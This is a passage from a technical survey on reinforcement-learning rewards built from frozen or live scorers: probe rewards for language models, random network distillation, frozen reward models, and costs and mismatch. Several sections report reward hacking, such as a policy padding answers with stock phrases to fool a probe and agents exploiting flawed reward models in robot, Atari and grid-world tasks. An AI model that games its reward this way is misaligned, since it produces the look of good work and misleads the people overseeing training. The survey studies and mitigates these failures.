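| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Yeung and Ramaswamy highlight the fall from 0.57 to 0.32, a loss of 25 percentage points. On separate test problems, the accuracy of the first answer fell further, from 55.0 to 23.6 percent. Partial credit may explain the difference, because the checker gives 0.1 to a wrong answer it can parse.

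In the second run, the policy learned to write in a style the probe associated with correct answers. The researchers counted seven kinds of stock phrase, such as "step by step" and "this works". Before probe training, 15 percent of the comparison model's attempts contained at least three kinds. Afterward, all of the second run's attempts did, and the phrases no longer had any useful correlation with correctness. In one attempt, the target was 25, but the policy offered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. The probe reads the activations before the answer appears, so a wrong answer after plausible reasoning cannot lower the probe's score.

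Yeung and Ramaswamy call the scorer in these runs a frozen reference model, but they reloaded it from the latest checkpoint each round. Only the probe appears to have stayed fixed, while the network that supplied its inputs followed the policy at a delay, as in the search agent TIPS. Scorer drift and misleading inputs were therefore both possible.

The stock phrases suggest that misleading inputs were a major cause. The probe had learned to associate style with correctness before the runs began, so a fully frozen scorer would probably have rewarded the same phrases. Scoring the final attempts with the starting checkpoint would show how much of the 0.99 came from the text alone.

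The researchers also report that training changed the model's internals. Adding the probe's direction (the pattern of activations the probe uses as a sign of correctness) to the activations of the first run's final model gave accuracy 8 points higher than adding a random direction of the same size. This is weak evidence, because it rests on about a hundred problems and the difference disappeared when the added directions were larger. Most of the gap also came from the random direction lowering accuracy, since the probe's direction raised it only from 23.7 to 25.3 percent.

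Grounding the reward in the checker's score helped, although delaying the scorer had not. Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's estimate by that score, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, however convincing its reasoning looked. Training stayed stable, and first-answer accuracy was 61.1 percent, compared with 58.3 percent with the checker's score alone. That difference could be due to chance.

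It is tempting to credit freezing for the contrast with RLFR, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways.

| | RLFR | Stanford probe reward |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 12 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters |
| Network that supplies the activations | Frozen | Reloaded each round |
| Other checks in the reward | Readability and specificity | None |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
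| Weight of the penalty for moving away from a reference model | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The smaller learning rate and the stronger penalty would both slow a policy's search for exploits, whichever network the probe reads.

### Internal features that did not help a robot

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026), a small study from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested internal signals without any training. It used Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot arm, in a simulator. A sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activations into many features, found some that varied with the task and its stages. In a small pilot, some of these were also associated with success.

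The study then sampled several short sequences of actions and had the robot carry out the one whose features scored highest. Both the robot's policy and the scorer were frozen, so drift was impossible. The chosen sequences scored much higher than random ones, but the robot completed its task on only one of four trials. Choosing sequences at random also succeeded once, as did choosing them by random features. Octo's normal procedure succeeded on all four trials, and the study's sampler without the feature scores succeeded on three.

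Four trials are too few to show that choosing actions by features does harm. Octo already succeeded on all four without the method, so the method could not improve on that. Choosing by features did no better than choosing at random, which suggests that the features carried little information about which action would work. This problem differs from a policy learning to fool a good scorer. Features associated with success across whole episodes may not identify the better of two actions at a given moment, and holding them fixed does not add that information.

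## Games and simulated robots: fixed networks inside the reward

Researchers put frozen networks inside exploration rewards for game-playing agents years before anyone did so for language models. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known example, random network distillation (RND). RND computes its reward from two networks, a frozen one and one that has to keep training.

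### A random network as a novelty detector

RND adds two networks to the policy. The target network starts with random weights and keeps them. It converts each game screen $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, which have no meaning in themselves. The predictor network, with weights $\phi$, trains on the screens the agent has visited to reproduce the target's output. Its error is the exploration bonus:

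$$i(x) = \big\|\hat f_\phi(x) - f(x)\big\|^2.$$

A neural network usually predicts better on inputs that resemble its training data, so the error is high on unfamiliar screens. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose. In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target on every input, which would eliminate the bonus, but ordinary training didn't produce such a predictor.

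On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where random moves almost never score, the RND agent averaged 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm without the bonus averaged 2,497, and an average human player scores 4,753. Agents trained on the bonus alone still found more than half of the rooms on the first level.

The predictor has to keep learning because the bonus fades only as it learns. Suppose the agent earns 1.0 on its first visit to a new room, and each visit cuts the predictor's error there by 10 percent. The agent can then never earn more than 10 in total from that room. If the room next door starts at 0.8, it becomes the better destination after three visits. With a frozen predictor, every visit to the first room earns 1.0, so a thousand visits earn 1,000 and the agent has no reason to go next door. Freezing the predictor rules out scorer drift but lets the agent collect reward indefinitely without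 seeing anything new.

The target has to stay fixed because, if its weights changed, the predictor's error would rise again in rooms the agent had already explored.

RND's predictor trains to reduce its own error, which pushes the reward down, whereas the scorer term of a shared network pushes it up. A scorer that learns during the run is not always a danger, because the effect depends on which way its learning moves the reward.

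*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the disappearance of the bonus over time as one of RND's two serious drawbacks. The bonus can also persist in dangerous situations. Burda and colleagues often saw their agent jump back and forth over a moving skull or step on and off disappearing bridges once it had collected the points it could reliably get. They suggest this happens because dangerous situations are hard to reach and so stay rare in the predictor's training data.

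### Unpredictable noise

RND was designed partly to address the noisy TV problem, which affected many earlier bonuses because they rewarded errors in predicting the next screen. RND's predictor instead receives the screen itself and must output a fixed function of it, so even a screen full of static has one correct output.

To test the difference, Burda and colleagues had the predictor forecast features of the next screen and kept everything else the same. The average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* dropped to 400, and the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near the boundary no predictor could reliably forecast which room would come next.

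A fixed target makes the correct answer predictable, but it does not limit the number of new inputs. Static shows a different picture each time, and the predictor may take very long to learn the target's output for every picture. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) notes that an agent rewarded by RND can still get stuck if its own actions trigger sufficiently varied noise.

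Later experiments support this. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, added a control to Mountain Car that freezes the car and replaces the agent's observation with random numbers. This reduced RND's coverage of the possible positions and speeds from 45.5 to 28.0 percent. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added noise to one room of a four-room maze. An agent using RND spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach a goal.

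Hou and colleagues propose rewarding improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. Their agent trains a model to predict the next observation, and its reward is the previous version's expected error minus the current version's. Static is equally unpredictable for both versions, so it should earn almost no reward. In Mountain Car, coverage fell only from 76.5 to 67.0 percent when the noise was available. This reward is closer to information gain than RND's bonus is, but it depends even more on the model changing. If the model were frozen, its previous and current versions would be identical, so the reward would always be zero.

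### Novelty and information gain within an episode

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) shows that, for infinitely wide networks, a variant of RND has errors distributed like the uncertainty of an exact Bayesian learner. This brings RND's bonus closer to information gain, which rewards the uncertainty that an observation removes, but RND still rewards the uncertainty that remains.

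They also keep the record of past observations in different places, which explains why freezing affects them so differently.

| | RND bonus | Information gain from a frozen scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Record of what the agent has seen | Predictor's weights | Belief, computed from the current history |
| When the record resets | Never during training | At the start of each episode |
| Effect of fixed weights | Revisiting earns the same bonus forever | Repeated evidence earns less as the belief becomes certain |

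In the four-box problem, once a frozen scorer assigns 99 percent probability to box 1, another beep can reduce its uncertainty only slightly. RND, by contrast, records where the agent has been only in its predictor, so freezing the predictor stops that recording.

A fixed scorer does not have to be a neural network. *Learning Q-network for Active Information Acquisition* (2019) trains a robot to follow moving targets and computes the reward from a Bayes filter, a standard procedure for updating a belief from measurements. The reinforcement learning update does not change the filter.

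*Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Sensor Selection in Maritime Surveillance* (Starodubov, Prabowo and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach in a simulated marina. Each second, the policy switches on one of five sensors (three cameras and two laser scanners) to track a small boat. The belief consists of 500 weighted guesses about the boat's position and velocity, which a fixed procedure moves forward in time and reweights after each measurement. The reward is the drop in the belief's entropy from just before each measurement to just after, scaled and limited to between −1 and 1. It is zero when no sensor could have observed the boat.

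Because the boat moves, the belief spreads out between measurements. The reward doesn't count this spreading, so the drops in entropy no longer telescope, and the total can keep growing for as long as the episode lasts. A simplified version of the problem suggests that the reward still favors tracking the boat closely over losing it and finding it again. Suppose the belief is a bell curve and the boat's movement adds 1 to its variance every second. A policy that keeps cutting the variance from 2 back to 1 earns 0.5 bits per second, while one that keeps cutting it from 10 to 9 earns 0.08. The same movement adds more entropy to a narrow belief than to a wide one, so an agent that tracks the boat closely has more entropy to remove each second.

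The trained policy performed almost as well as switching on all five sensors. In the zone farthest from the marina, both approaches lost track of the boat about 45 percent of the time, compared with more than 60 percent for choosing sensors at random. The reward is ungrounded, like the one that led the tutor to steer its students. But this policy can only choose which sensor to use and can't influence its readings. The filter also has a reasonable model of how the sensors behave, so misleading inputs are much harder to produce.

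### A discriminator that learns alongside the policy

Sometimes no ready-made scorer exists, and it has to learn during the same run as the policy. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the problems this causes. In its main example, an agent looks at a cluttered image through a small window, which it can move several times. A network called the discriminator then identifies the handwritten digit in the image. If $\tau$ is everything the agent has seen and $y$ is the true digit, one common reward is

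$$r = \log q_\phi(y \mid \tau) - \log p(y),$$

where $q_\phi(y \mid \tau)$ is the discriminator's probability for the true digit and $p(y)$ is the probability before the agent looks, here 1/10. This is the log-probability gain over the whole episode, so the reward is grounded.

Early in training, each network makes it harder for the other to learn. The policy looks at uninformative parts of the image, so the discriminator has little to learn from. The discriminator's probabilities are unreliable, so a useful glimpse may get a lower reward than a useless one.

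To measure the damage, the researchers trained one system until it converged, froze its discriminator, and used the frozen discriminator to reward a new policy on the same task. Training was faster and more stable, and accuracy was higher, than with a discriminator that was still learning. This held for the reward above and for a simpler one based only on whether the discriminator's best guess is correct.

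The paper calls this a "reward hacking" experiment, but the term refers to the researchers replacing one discriminator with another. The policy did not exploit anything. The experiment shows that a fixed scorer can give a less noisy reward, but it provides no evidence about whether freezing prevents unearned reward.

The conditions were also unusually good for a frozen scorer. The discriminator came from a finished run on the same task, so it had trained on the kind of glimpses a good policy takes. The new policy could choose where to look but could not alter the image. However, the researchers needed a complete training run to get the discriminator, so the method is useful for diagnosis but does not save training.

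Their practical remedy is to change the formula and let the discriminator keep learning. Suppose the correct probability of the true digit is $p$ and the discriminator reports $p + \delta$, where the error $\delta$ averages zero. The logarithm turns this unbiased error into a bias of about

$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]}{2p^2}$$

in natural units. If $p$ is 0.2 and the discriminator is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or too low, the reward is too low by 0.21 bits on average. If $p$ is 0.8, the same errors make it too low by only 0.01 bits. The bias is therefore worst early in training, when the agent has seen little that identifies the digit.

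The plain difference in probability, $q_\phi(y \mid \tau) - p(y)$, has no such bias. The researchers also set negative values to zero, because an ideal discriminator should rarely give the true digit a lower probability than it had at the start. This clipping doesn't recreate the loophole from the four-box problem, because the difference is measured from a fixed starting probability, not from the previous turn's belief.

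All three rewards worked about equally well with the frozen discriminator. When the discriminator was learning, the clipped difference came much closer to the frozen result than the other two did. So the logarithm's disadvantage seems to come from the noise, and a better formula recovered most of the benefit of freezing in this task.

Another of the paper's tasks shows why a frozen discriminator is sometimes not an option. An agent in a four-room maze receives one of 128 arbitrary labels and has to end its walk somewhere that lets the discriminator recover the label. The labels have no assigned places before training, so the policy and the discriminator have to learn the assignment together. Freezing the discriminator in advance would fix the assignment and leave the agent no skills of its own to discover.

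### A frozen reward model in seven tasks

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (June 2026) tests more directly whether a policy can exploit a learned model whose weights are frozen, though its reward is for completing a task rather than for exploring.

The study uses four small grid worlds and three simulated robots. Every task has a flaw in the reward the agent observes, and the researchers separately record true performance, which the agent never sees. They first train a reward model on data without exploits. This data comes from versions of the grid worlds without the flaw and, for the robots, from random movements, which are unlikely to trigger it.

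In the control experiment, the researchers then froze the reward model and kept training the policy on that model's predictions instead of the observed reward. They compared the resulting agent with an "Oracle" agent trained on the true reward, running each ten times.

| Task | Flaw in the observed reward | Result with the frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A tile gives +5 but draws the agent into moving the box the wrong way | Matched the Oracle |
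| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 | Matched the Oracle |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding the tip in one small region for 15 steps gives +50 | Matched the Oracle |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | Running fast with the front end low gives a bonus | Matched the Oracle on average |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Hard impacts at high speed give a bonus | Matched the Oracle on average, but one run exploited the model |
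| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut goes unpunished when no supervisor is present | Collapsed, with nine of ten runs below the worst Oracle run |
| Tomato Watering | Stepping on a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | True performance fell while the observed reward rose |

Freezing was enough in five of the seven tasks. In those five, the flaw was in the environment's reward signal, and the frozen model had learned the reward without the flaw. A reward model that kept learning would have picked up the bonus from the agent's new experience and passed it on to the policy. This is another route to scorer drift, because the policy changes the scorer's training data even though the two share no weights.

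The policy did poorly in Absent Supervisor because the frozen model had to predict rewards for scenes unlike any it had trained on. A supervisor was always present during pretraining but only half the time afterward. The paper describes the result as reward hacking, but the observed reward also stayed low, and the paper plots the model's predictions only for the robot tasks. The policy may have exploited an overestimate, or it may simply have followed a model that was wrong.

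Tomato Watering is a clear case of misleading input. A reward model can correctly learn that watered tomatoes are good and still give a high reward when a bucket on the agent's head makes everything look like a watered tomato.

In Ant, agents trained on the frozen model collected about 2.7 times as much observed reward as those trained with the study's own method, and the model's predictions rose along with this flawed reward. In the worst run, the predicted total rose far above what any agent could actually achieve, while true performance collapsed. This happened in only one run, so it barely changed the average. Three of the ten frozen-model runs ended below the worst Oracle run, compared with two for the study's own method. In HalfCheetah, the numbers were three and one.

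### Screening new experience

The study's own method, modification-considering value learning (MCVL), lets the reward model keep learning but screens the transitions it learns from. A transition consists of one state, the action taken there, the reward and the state that follows.

1. The agent compares the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, it stores the transition and carries on.
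2. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it makes two temporary copies of itself. One trains for thousands of updates with the new transition included, and the other trains for just as long without it.
3. It runs both resulting policies and scores them with its current reward model and its current estimate of future rewards, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. It stores the transition only if including it did not lower the score. Otherwise it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

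If the agent in Rocks and Diamonds flips the switch and receives +10 for a rock, the copy that trains on this transition learns to collect rocks. That copy scores worse because the current reward model still assigns −1 to a rock. The agent therefore rejects the transition before it can affect the reward model.

The screening needs a long trial. It was unreliable in a variant that compared the policy before and after a single update. One update hardly changes the policy, and by the time the behavior does change, the scoring model has already learned to assign the exploit a high value.

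MCVL performed about as well as the Oracle in all seven tasks. Its advantage over plain freezing is clearest in Absent Supervisor. The comparison in Tomato Watering isn't fair, because the researchers gave MCVL a simulator that the bucket does not affect and gave the frozen model nothing comparable. In the other five tasks, screening added little to average performance. It also made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

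MCVL still depends on the model it starts with. Without any pretraining on clean data, it did no better than an ordinary agent that exploits the flaw. If the reward model already assigns high reward to the wrong thing, screening will let more of it through. Changing Absent Supervisor to show ten supervisors instead of one made the screening less consistent because the reward model's predictions became inaccurate, even though the change was purely visual.

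The paper guarantees that if the estimated total reward of both trial policies is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, MCVL never accepts a transition that makes the resulting policy worse by more than $2\epsilon$. Small errors at each step can make $\epsilon$ large. The Ant and HalfCheetah experiments score policies over 1,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, so an error of 0.1 at every step can add up to 10 points. The guarantee then allows a loss of up to 20 points from one accepted transition, and it does not cover how losses from many transitions might accumulate.

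### Where a frozen model has to be right

A frozen model has to be accurate on the situations the policy will reach later, and accuracy on its training data does not ensure this. This requirement is hard to meet because the policy moves toward whatever the model scores highly, including anything it scores too highly. Policies over-optimize static reward models in RLHF in the same way.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran almost the same test as the digit experiment and got the opposite result. Their agents learned nine Atari games from a reward model trained on comparisons between short clips of play. In most runs, including those behind this test, a program made the comparisons using the game's true score. The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run on each game and used it to train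 a new agent from scratch.

The finished model did not significantly outperform one that learned alongside the agent in any game, and it did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The predicted reward rose while the actual score fell sharply, because the new agents had found loopholes in the model.

The range of situations the policy can reach probably explains much of the difference. An agent that moves a window over an image can only produce more glimpses of images like those the discriminator has trained on. A new Atari agent can play in ways that the earlier agent never did, and no one has compared clips of that play. When the reward model keeps learning, exploits appear in the clips, the comparisons mark them as bad, and training on those comparisons corrects the model. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. Their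 updates helped because every comparison brought in new information about the true score, which a live scorer that only copies the policy's weights does not receive.

Another way to meet the requirement is to restrict where the policy goes. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) does this for agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. It trains RND's predictor on the recorded states and actions, freezes both networks, and uses the prediction error as a penalty for unfamiliar actions instead of a bonus. The error never fades, which helps here because actions missing from the recordings should be penalized throughout training. The penalty also pulls the policy toward the data on which the predictor is accurate. On simulated walking and running tasks, the method did about as well as one that uses up to 50 networks to estimate uncertainty.

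Even so, the frozen penalty did not work with every design. In a simple version, it distinguished familiar actions from unfamiliar ones, but the policy could not learn to choose the actions with a low penalty. Nikulin and colleagues fixed this by changing how the target network combines states and actions. They also kept the predictor no larger than the target, because a larger predictor sometimes matched the target on actions outside the recordings, where the penalty should have been high.

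## What a frozen scorer costs in compute and bias

Measuring beliefs takes extra computation whether or not the scorer is frozen. *A²TGPO*, which uses a live scorer, adds one forward pass (one run of text through the network) over the true answer at every turn. A frozen scorer requires keeping a second copy of the model in memory and rules out a shortcut that works with a live scorer. Freezing also keeps the scorer's abilities and knowledge at their starting level, which can bias the reward as the policy changes.

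### Counting forward passes

Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a question, with nine searches in each. The scorer must compute a belief after every search, plus one starting belief that all the attempts share, for a total of 145. The amount of compute depends on how much text the scorer processes more than once. The table covers the nine beliefs in one attempt, leaving out the question and assuming that each search adds 500 tokens and the true answer has 10.

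| Method | Tokens processed | Passes run one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Read from the beginning for each belief | 22,590 | 9 |
| Pad all nine inputs to the same length and run them together | 40,590 | 1 |
| Read the attempt once, store the results, then add the answer at nine points | 4,590 | 2 |

*CIGPO* pads sequences so that the scoring passes can run as one batch. This adds arithmetic but uses the GPU more efficiently, and it made scoring about three times faster than running the passes separately. Attempts in that system have at most three turns, so the batch takes about as long as a single pass. Padding would waste more computation on the longer attempts in the table.

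The last method, caching, allows a live model's beliefs to be read with little compute. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) takes up to 16 points in a finished solution, appends a phrase such as "So the final answer is" at each one, and reads the model's probabilities for the next token. Each reading processes about 10 tokens. For the 7B model OLMo-3 on math problems, 16 readings add 160 tokens to a solution that averages 1,327, and they account for 1.3 percent of the arithmetic in a training step. On programming problems, where each reading covers more tokens, the share stayed below 5 percent for all three models tested.

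The policy's cached results depend on its weights, so a frozen scorer can't reuse them and has to process the solution itself. By the same accounting, a frozen scorer of the same size would bring the share for OLMo-3 on math to about 12 percent. The increase in training time should be smaller, because a model can process many tokens at once but has to generate them one at a time. Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *C-MIG* that a frozen scorer added about 3.4 percent to each training step of a medical diagnosis agent.

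GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model already requires running that model on every attempt. If the same model is the scorer, one pass could produce both the penalty and the score, provided that the scorer's input is the attempt itself. The scorer in *CIGPO* takes the question and the documents without the agent's own words, so it needs a separate pass.

### Memory for a second model

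The model in *CIGPO* has 3.09 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy takes 6.2 GB, about an eighth of the 48 GB on the project's two GPUs. The copy doesn't need memory for gradients or the optimizer's running averages, which take up much of the memory during training.

*CIGPO* needs no extra memory for the frozen copy because it is already loaded for GRPO's penalty. Miao and colleagues use separate models for the penalty and for scoring, so their scorer takes up additional memory. A system that omits the penalty, as some recent ones do, would also have to load a copy just for scoring.

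### Other ways to compute the reward

*PAIR* (2026) computes rewards from activations that the policy already produces while writing. This takes about 0.2 milliseconds per step of an attempt and no additional forward pass. In the larger of its estimates, computing all the rewards takes about 2.5 minutes, compared with 107 GPU-hours for a language model acting as a judge. Using this kind of readout on a frozen copy saves less compute, because the copy has to process the text first.

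Estimating beliefs from sampled answers takes much more compute than reading probabilities. Hu and colleagues sampled twelve answers for each belief and checked their meaning, which made training 1.9 times slower. Over 300 steps, this added about 19 hours of wall-clock time, or 150 GPU-hours.

Checking facts by web search can cost even more. Prasad and colleagues spent about $2,500 on roughly 360 steps of training with probes on a frozen copy, or $7 per step. They estimate that the same budget would have covered three to five steps, at $500 to $830 each, if Gemini had searched the web to judge each repair. The probes learned from Gemini's earlier fact-checks, which the researchers paid for once instead of at every step. The saving comes from using probes, not from freezing the model. Because the probes also worked on the trained policy's activations, a deployed system needs only one model.

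### When poor beliefs hide good questions

A scorer can't reward an agent for finding evidence that the scorer doesn't understand. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* studies a related problem in agents rewarded only for the final outcome. In one task, MediQ, the agent questions a simulated patient and chooses a diagnosis. In another, it estimates a user's preferences by asking the user to choose between items. The reward rose as Qwen2.5-7B trained on these tasks, but the model's questions did not become more informative and sometimes became less informative.

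The experiment with substitute belief updaters, described in the first section, helps explain why. Informative questions correlated much more strongly with reward when a better updater interpreted the replies, so the agent's own poor beliefs had obscured the value of those questions.

Training also made the agent less dependent on the patient's answers. Replacing every patient reply in MediQ with "Unknown" lowered accuracy by 10.75 points before reinforcement learning (from 41.25 to 30.5 percent) but by only 5.5 points afterward (from 61.0 to 55.5 percent). The trained agent also stuck to its first judgment more often.

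The paper models this as a trap with two sides. Let $I$ be how much the agent's questions would improve an ideal reasoner's belief, and $C$ how much improvement the agent's own belief absorbs. When both are small, a training update with step size $\eta$ can raise them by at most about

$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\,C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C),$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are constants that depend on the problem. If $\eta\alpha$ is 0.1 and $C$ is 0.02, one update can raise $I$ by no more than 0.002. An agent that absorbs little evidence has little incentive to ask better questions, and its poor questions then give it little to absorb.

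This is a reason to compute beliefs outside the policy even if reward hacking is not a concern, provided the outside beliefs are better than the policy's own. The substitute updaters in the experiment met that condition. A frozen copy of the starting policy would have the same weakness as the agent, and would keep it because the copy is never trained.

The paper's own remedy, AREW, marks each question as good or bad by whether the reply revealed anything new, which doesn't require a scorer's belief. A fuller version also marks each belief update by whether the agent's stated confidence in the truth rose. AREW then shifts credit within an attempt from steps marked bad to steps marked good. In one version of the preference task, the score rose from 18.3 with ordinary training to 32.0 when AREW marked only the questions and 80.3 when it marked both. In MediQ, the corresponding scores were 50.5,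 57.3 and 61.3.

AREW seems to tolerate some wrong marks, but the evidence is erratic. In the same preference task, randomly reversing 10 percent of the marks lowered the score to 40.0, while reversing 20 percent gave 65.0. The score was still 30.3, well above ordinary training, when half were reversed, which should make the marks no better than chance. Either results vary widely between runs, or some of the benefit doesn't depend on the marks being right.

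### Errors that grow over a long attempt

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* that an agent can reach a point after which its belief no longer improves on average. They measure the agent's distance from the truth by $\Psi = -\log b(x^*)$, which is zero when the agent is certain of the right answer. The proof assumes, among other things, that beyond some threshold the error in each belief update grows at least in proportion to this distance.

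Their measurements on the preference task fit the assumption for Qwen2.5 7B and 32B. A frozen language model that reads a long, confused transcript may have the same problem, and the 32B result suggests that a bigger scorer won't necessarily solve it.

These errors also distort how training assigns credit to the agent's actions. If an agent asks three good questions, loses track and then asks twelve useless ones, training on the final outcome can make the good questions less likely, because the estimate of their value includes everything that happened afterward. Zou and colleagues' method, T3, ends a training attempt when progress stalls, for example when the agent starts repeating itself. T3 improved performance by up to 30 points and reduced generated tokens by up to 34 percent.

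When a task has a finite list of possible answers, an ordinary program can measure progress exactly by counting how many answers remain consistent with the replies. If all the remaining answers are equally likely, cutting the list from 64 to 16 provides 2 bits of information. The program needs no second language model and does not become outdated as the policy trains.

### How strong the scorer needs to be

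A grounded scorer has an easier task than the agent because it is given the true answer and only has to judge whether the evidence makes that answer more likely. Miao and colleagues argue that this is a basic ability of language models, so a scorer doesn't need expert medical knowledge. Their results are consistent with this. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B named the exact diagnosis in only 0.3 percent of cases on the training benchmark, yet rewards from a frozen base model raised the average score across four medical benchmarks to 24.7, compared with 19.6 for an outcome-only method.

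IGPO, which scores with the live policy, reached 22.2 in the same comparison. With a 7B policy, the frozen system again led, 27.1 to 24.1. Unlike IGPO, the frozen system also rewards the agent for summarizing documents well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing.

*CoME* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a scorer gains from training on the kind of reasoning it scores, by comparing a trained scorer with a model used without that training. The reasoning comes from an agent that operates a phone. Before each action, the agent describes the screen, plans the next subtask and decides what to do. The scorer measures how much each stage raises the log-probability of the correct action.

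| Scorer | Reward accuracy | Agent's accuracy in choosing actions |
|---|---|---|
| Without special training | 82.24% | 66.64% |
| With special training | 84.68% | 66.98% |

An agent trained on examples chosen only by whether the action was correct reached 65.37 percent accuracy. The untrained scorer therefore provided about four-fifths of the benefit of using information gain.

A larger scorer didn't improve the agent's overall result, which was 66.85 percent with a 72B scorer and 66.98 percent with a 7B one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger model already predicts the correct action well without the reasoning, so adding the reasoning improves the prediction less. The larger model's scores separated good reasoning from bad less clearly, although the agent trained with it was better at clicking on the right part of the screen.

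These results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues used the scores to select pairs of good and bad examples on which to train the agent. An agent that trains against a scorer for hundreds of updates has many more chances to find the scorer's errors. Some answers are also hard for any language model to score. *CIGPO* notes that its reward may be noisy when the true answer is long or ambiguous.

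### When the scorer and the policy know different things

A scorer that was good enough at the start can become a poor match for the policy. With the search agents, for example, a frozen scorer keeps giving a large reward for looking up an answer the policy has already learned.

The frozen scorer can also undervalue evidence the policy has learned to use. Suppose two documents together imply the answer, but only after a calculation the starting model can't do. Reading the second document raises the frozen scorer's probability for the answer from 0.05 to 0.06, which earns 0.26 bits under log-probability gain. The trained policy can do the calculation, and its probability rises from 0.05 to 0.70. A live scorer would give 3.8 bits, while the frozen reward barely distinguishes the most useful document from an irrelevant one.

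A scorer much stronger than the policy causes the opposite error. It can reward a medical agent for ordering a test whose result the agent can't interpret, although ordering it may still help if training on the final diagnosis later teaches the agent to read the result. This error may be one reason why similarity between scorer and policy mattered more than the scorer's strength in the TIPS experiments.

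A designer can check for mismatch by running both models on the same attempts. Wu and colleagues did this with EDIT-RL and found a small difference. RLP lets its baseline follow the policy slowly to keep the gap from growing too large.

### Readouts that become outdated

A fixed readout attached to a changing network has a different problem, because training may change the meaning of the activations it learned to interpret. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* therefore avoids using such a readout during reinforcement learning. One of its methods finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a change in confidence. In tests before training, this direction located the turning points in a solution better than every baseline in seven of eight comparisons. But keeping it accurate during reinforcement learning would require refitting it as the weights changed, which would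 take far more compute than asking the model for its answer.

The paper does not measure how quickly the direction becomes outdated. The probes that Prasad and colleagues used still worked on the trained policy after about 360 updates, so it need not happen quickly, although a longer or more aggressive run could give a different result. Running the probes on a frozen copy avoids this risk during training but requires the extra memory and reading time.

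The fork-placement method also limits the damage from a wrong belief. It uses the live model's beliefs only to choose where to branch a solution into two continuations. The reward comes from checking the final answers, so a wrong belief can waste a branch but doesn't give unearned reward. With OLMo-3-7B, the method averaged 23.3 percent on three math benchmarks, compared with 20.7 percent for the best baseline. It is an option when someone can check the final answer and sample extra continuations.

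### Refreshing the frozen copy

Designers can reduce mismatch by copying the policy's current weights into the scorer from time to time. Each new copy has learned the same answers and writing style as the policy and can follow the same evidence. At the interval that worked best in TIPS, about 200 updates, the scorer is 100 updates old on average, which is about the lag of a moving average with a decay of 0.99. Unlike a moving average, the refreshed scorer stays fixed between copies, so any change in the reward in that time must come from the policy's behavior or the mix of problems.

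Refreshing the scorer also allows it to drift, one refresh at a time. Suppose training happens to shift the policy so that, after the dead button's empty reply, it gives box 1 a probability of 0.75. The original frozen scorer still gives no reward for pressing the button. At the next refresh, the scorer takes on the shifted belief, and under entropy reduction pressing the button earns 0.79 bits for the next 200 updates. The policy then learns to press it. A grounded reward would prevent this, because with the same shifted belief, pressing the button would lose 0.79 bits on average.

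Before each refresh, a designer could run the old and new copies of the scorer on a fixed set of histories for which the correct belief is known. The set should include worthless evidence, such as empty replies and answers to leading questions. If the new copy gives this evidence higher rewards than the old one did, the designer can keep the old copy. The check takes only a few forward passes per history, but it can't detect an exploit unlike anything in the set. Any probes attached to the scorer would need a similar check.

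Some researchers refresh the model used for GRPO's penalty, which is a different procedure. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this a reference reset. In the paper's main test, models learn to summarize Reddit posts. A fixed reward model supplies the reward, and a separate, stronger one judges how often the summaries beat human-written ones.

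| Model | Win rate, fixed reference | Win rate, reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The results were less favorable on AlpacaFarm, a test of following general instructions. Resets raised a 0.5B model's win rate from 16.9 to 17.4 percent but lowered a 3B model's from 52.8 to 49.2 percent.

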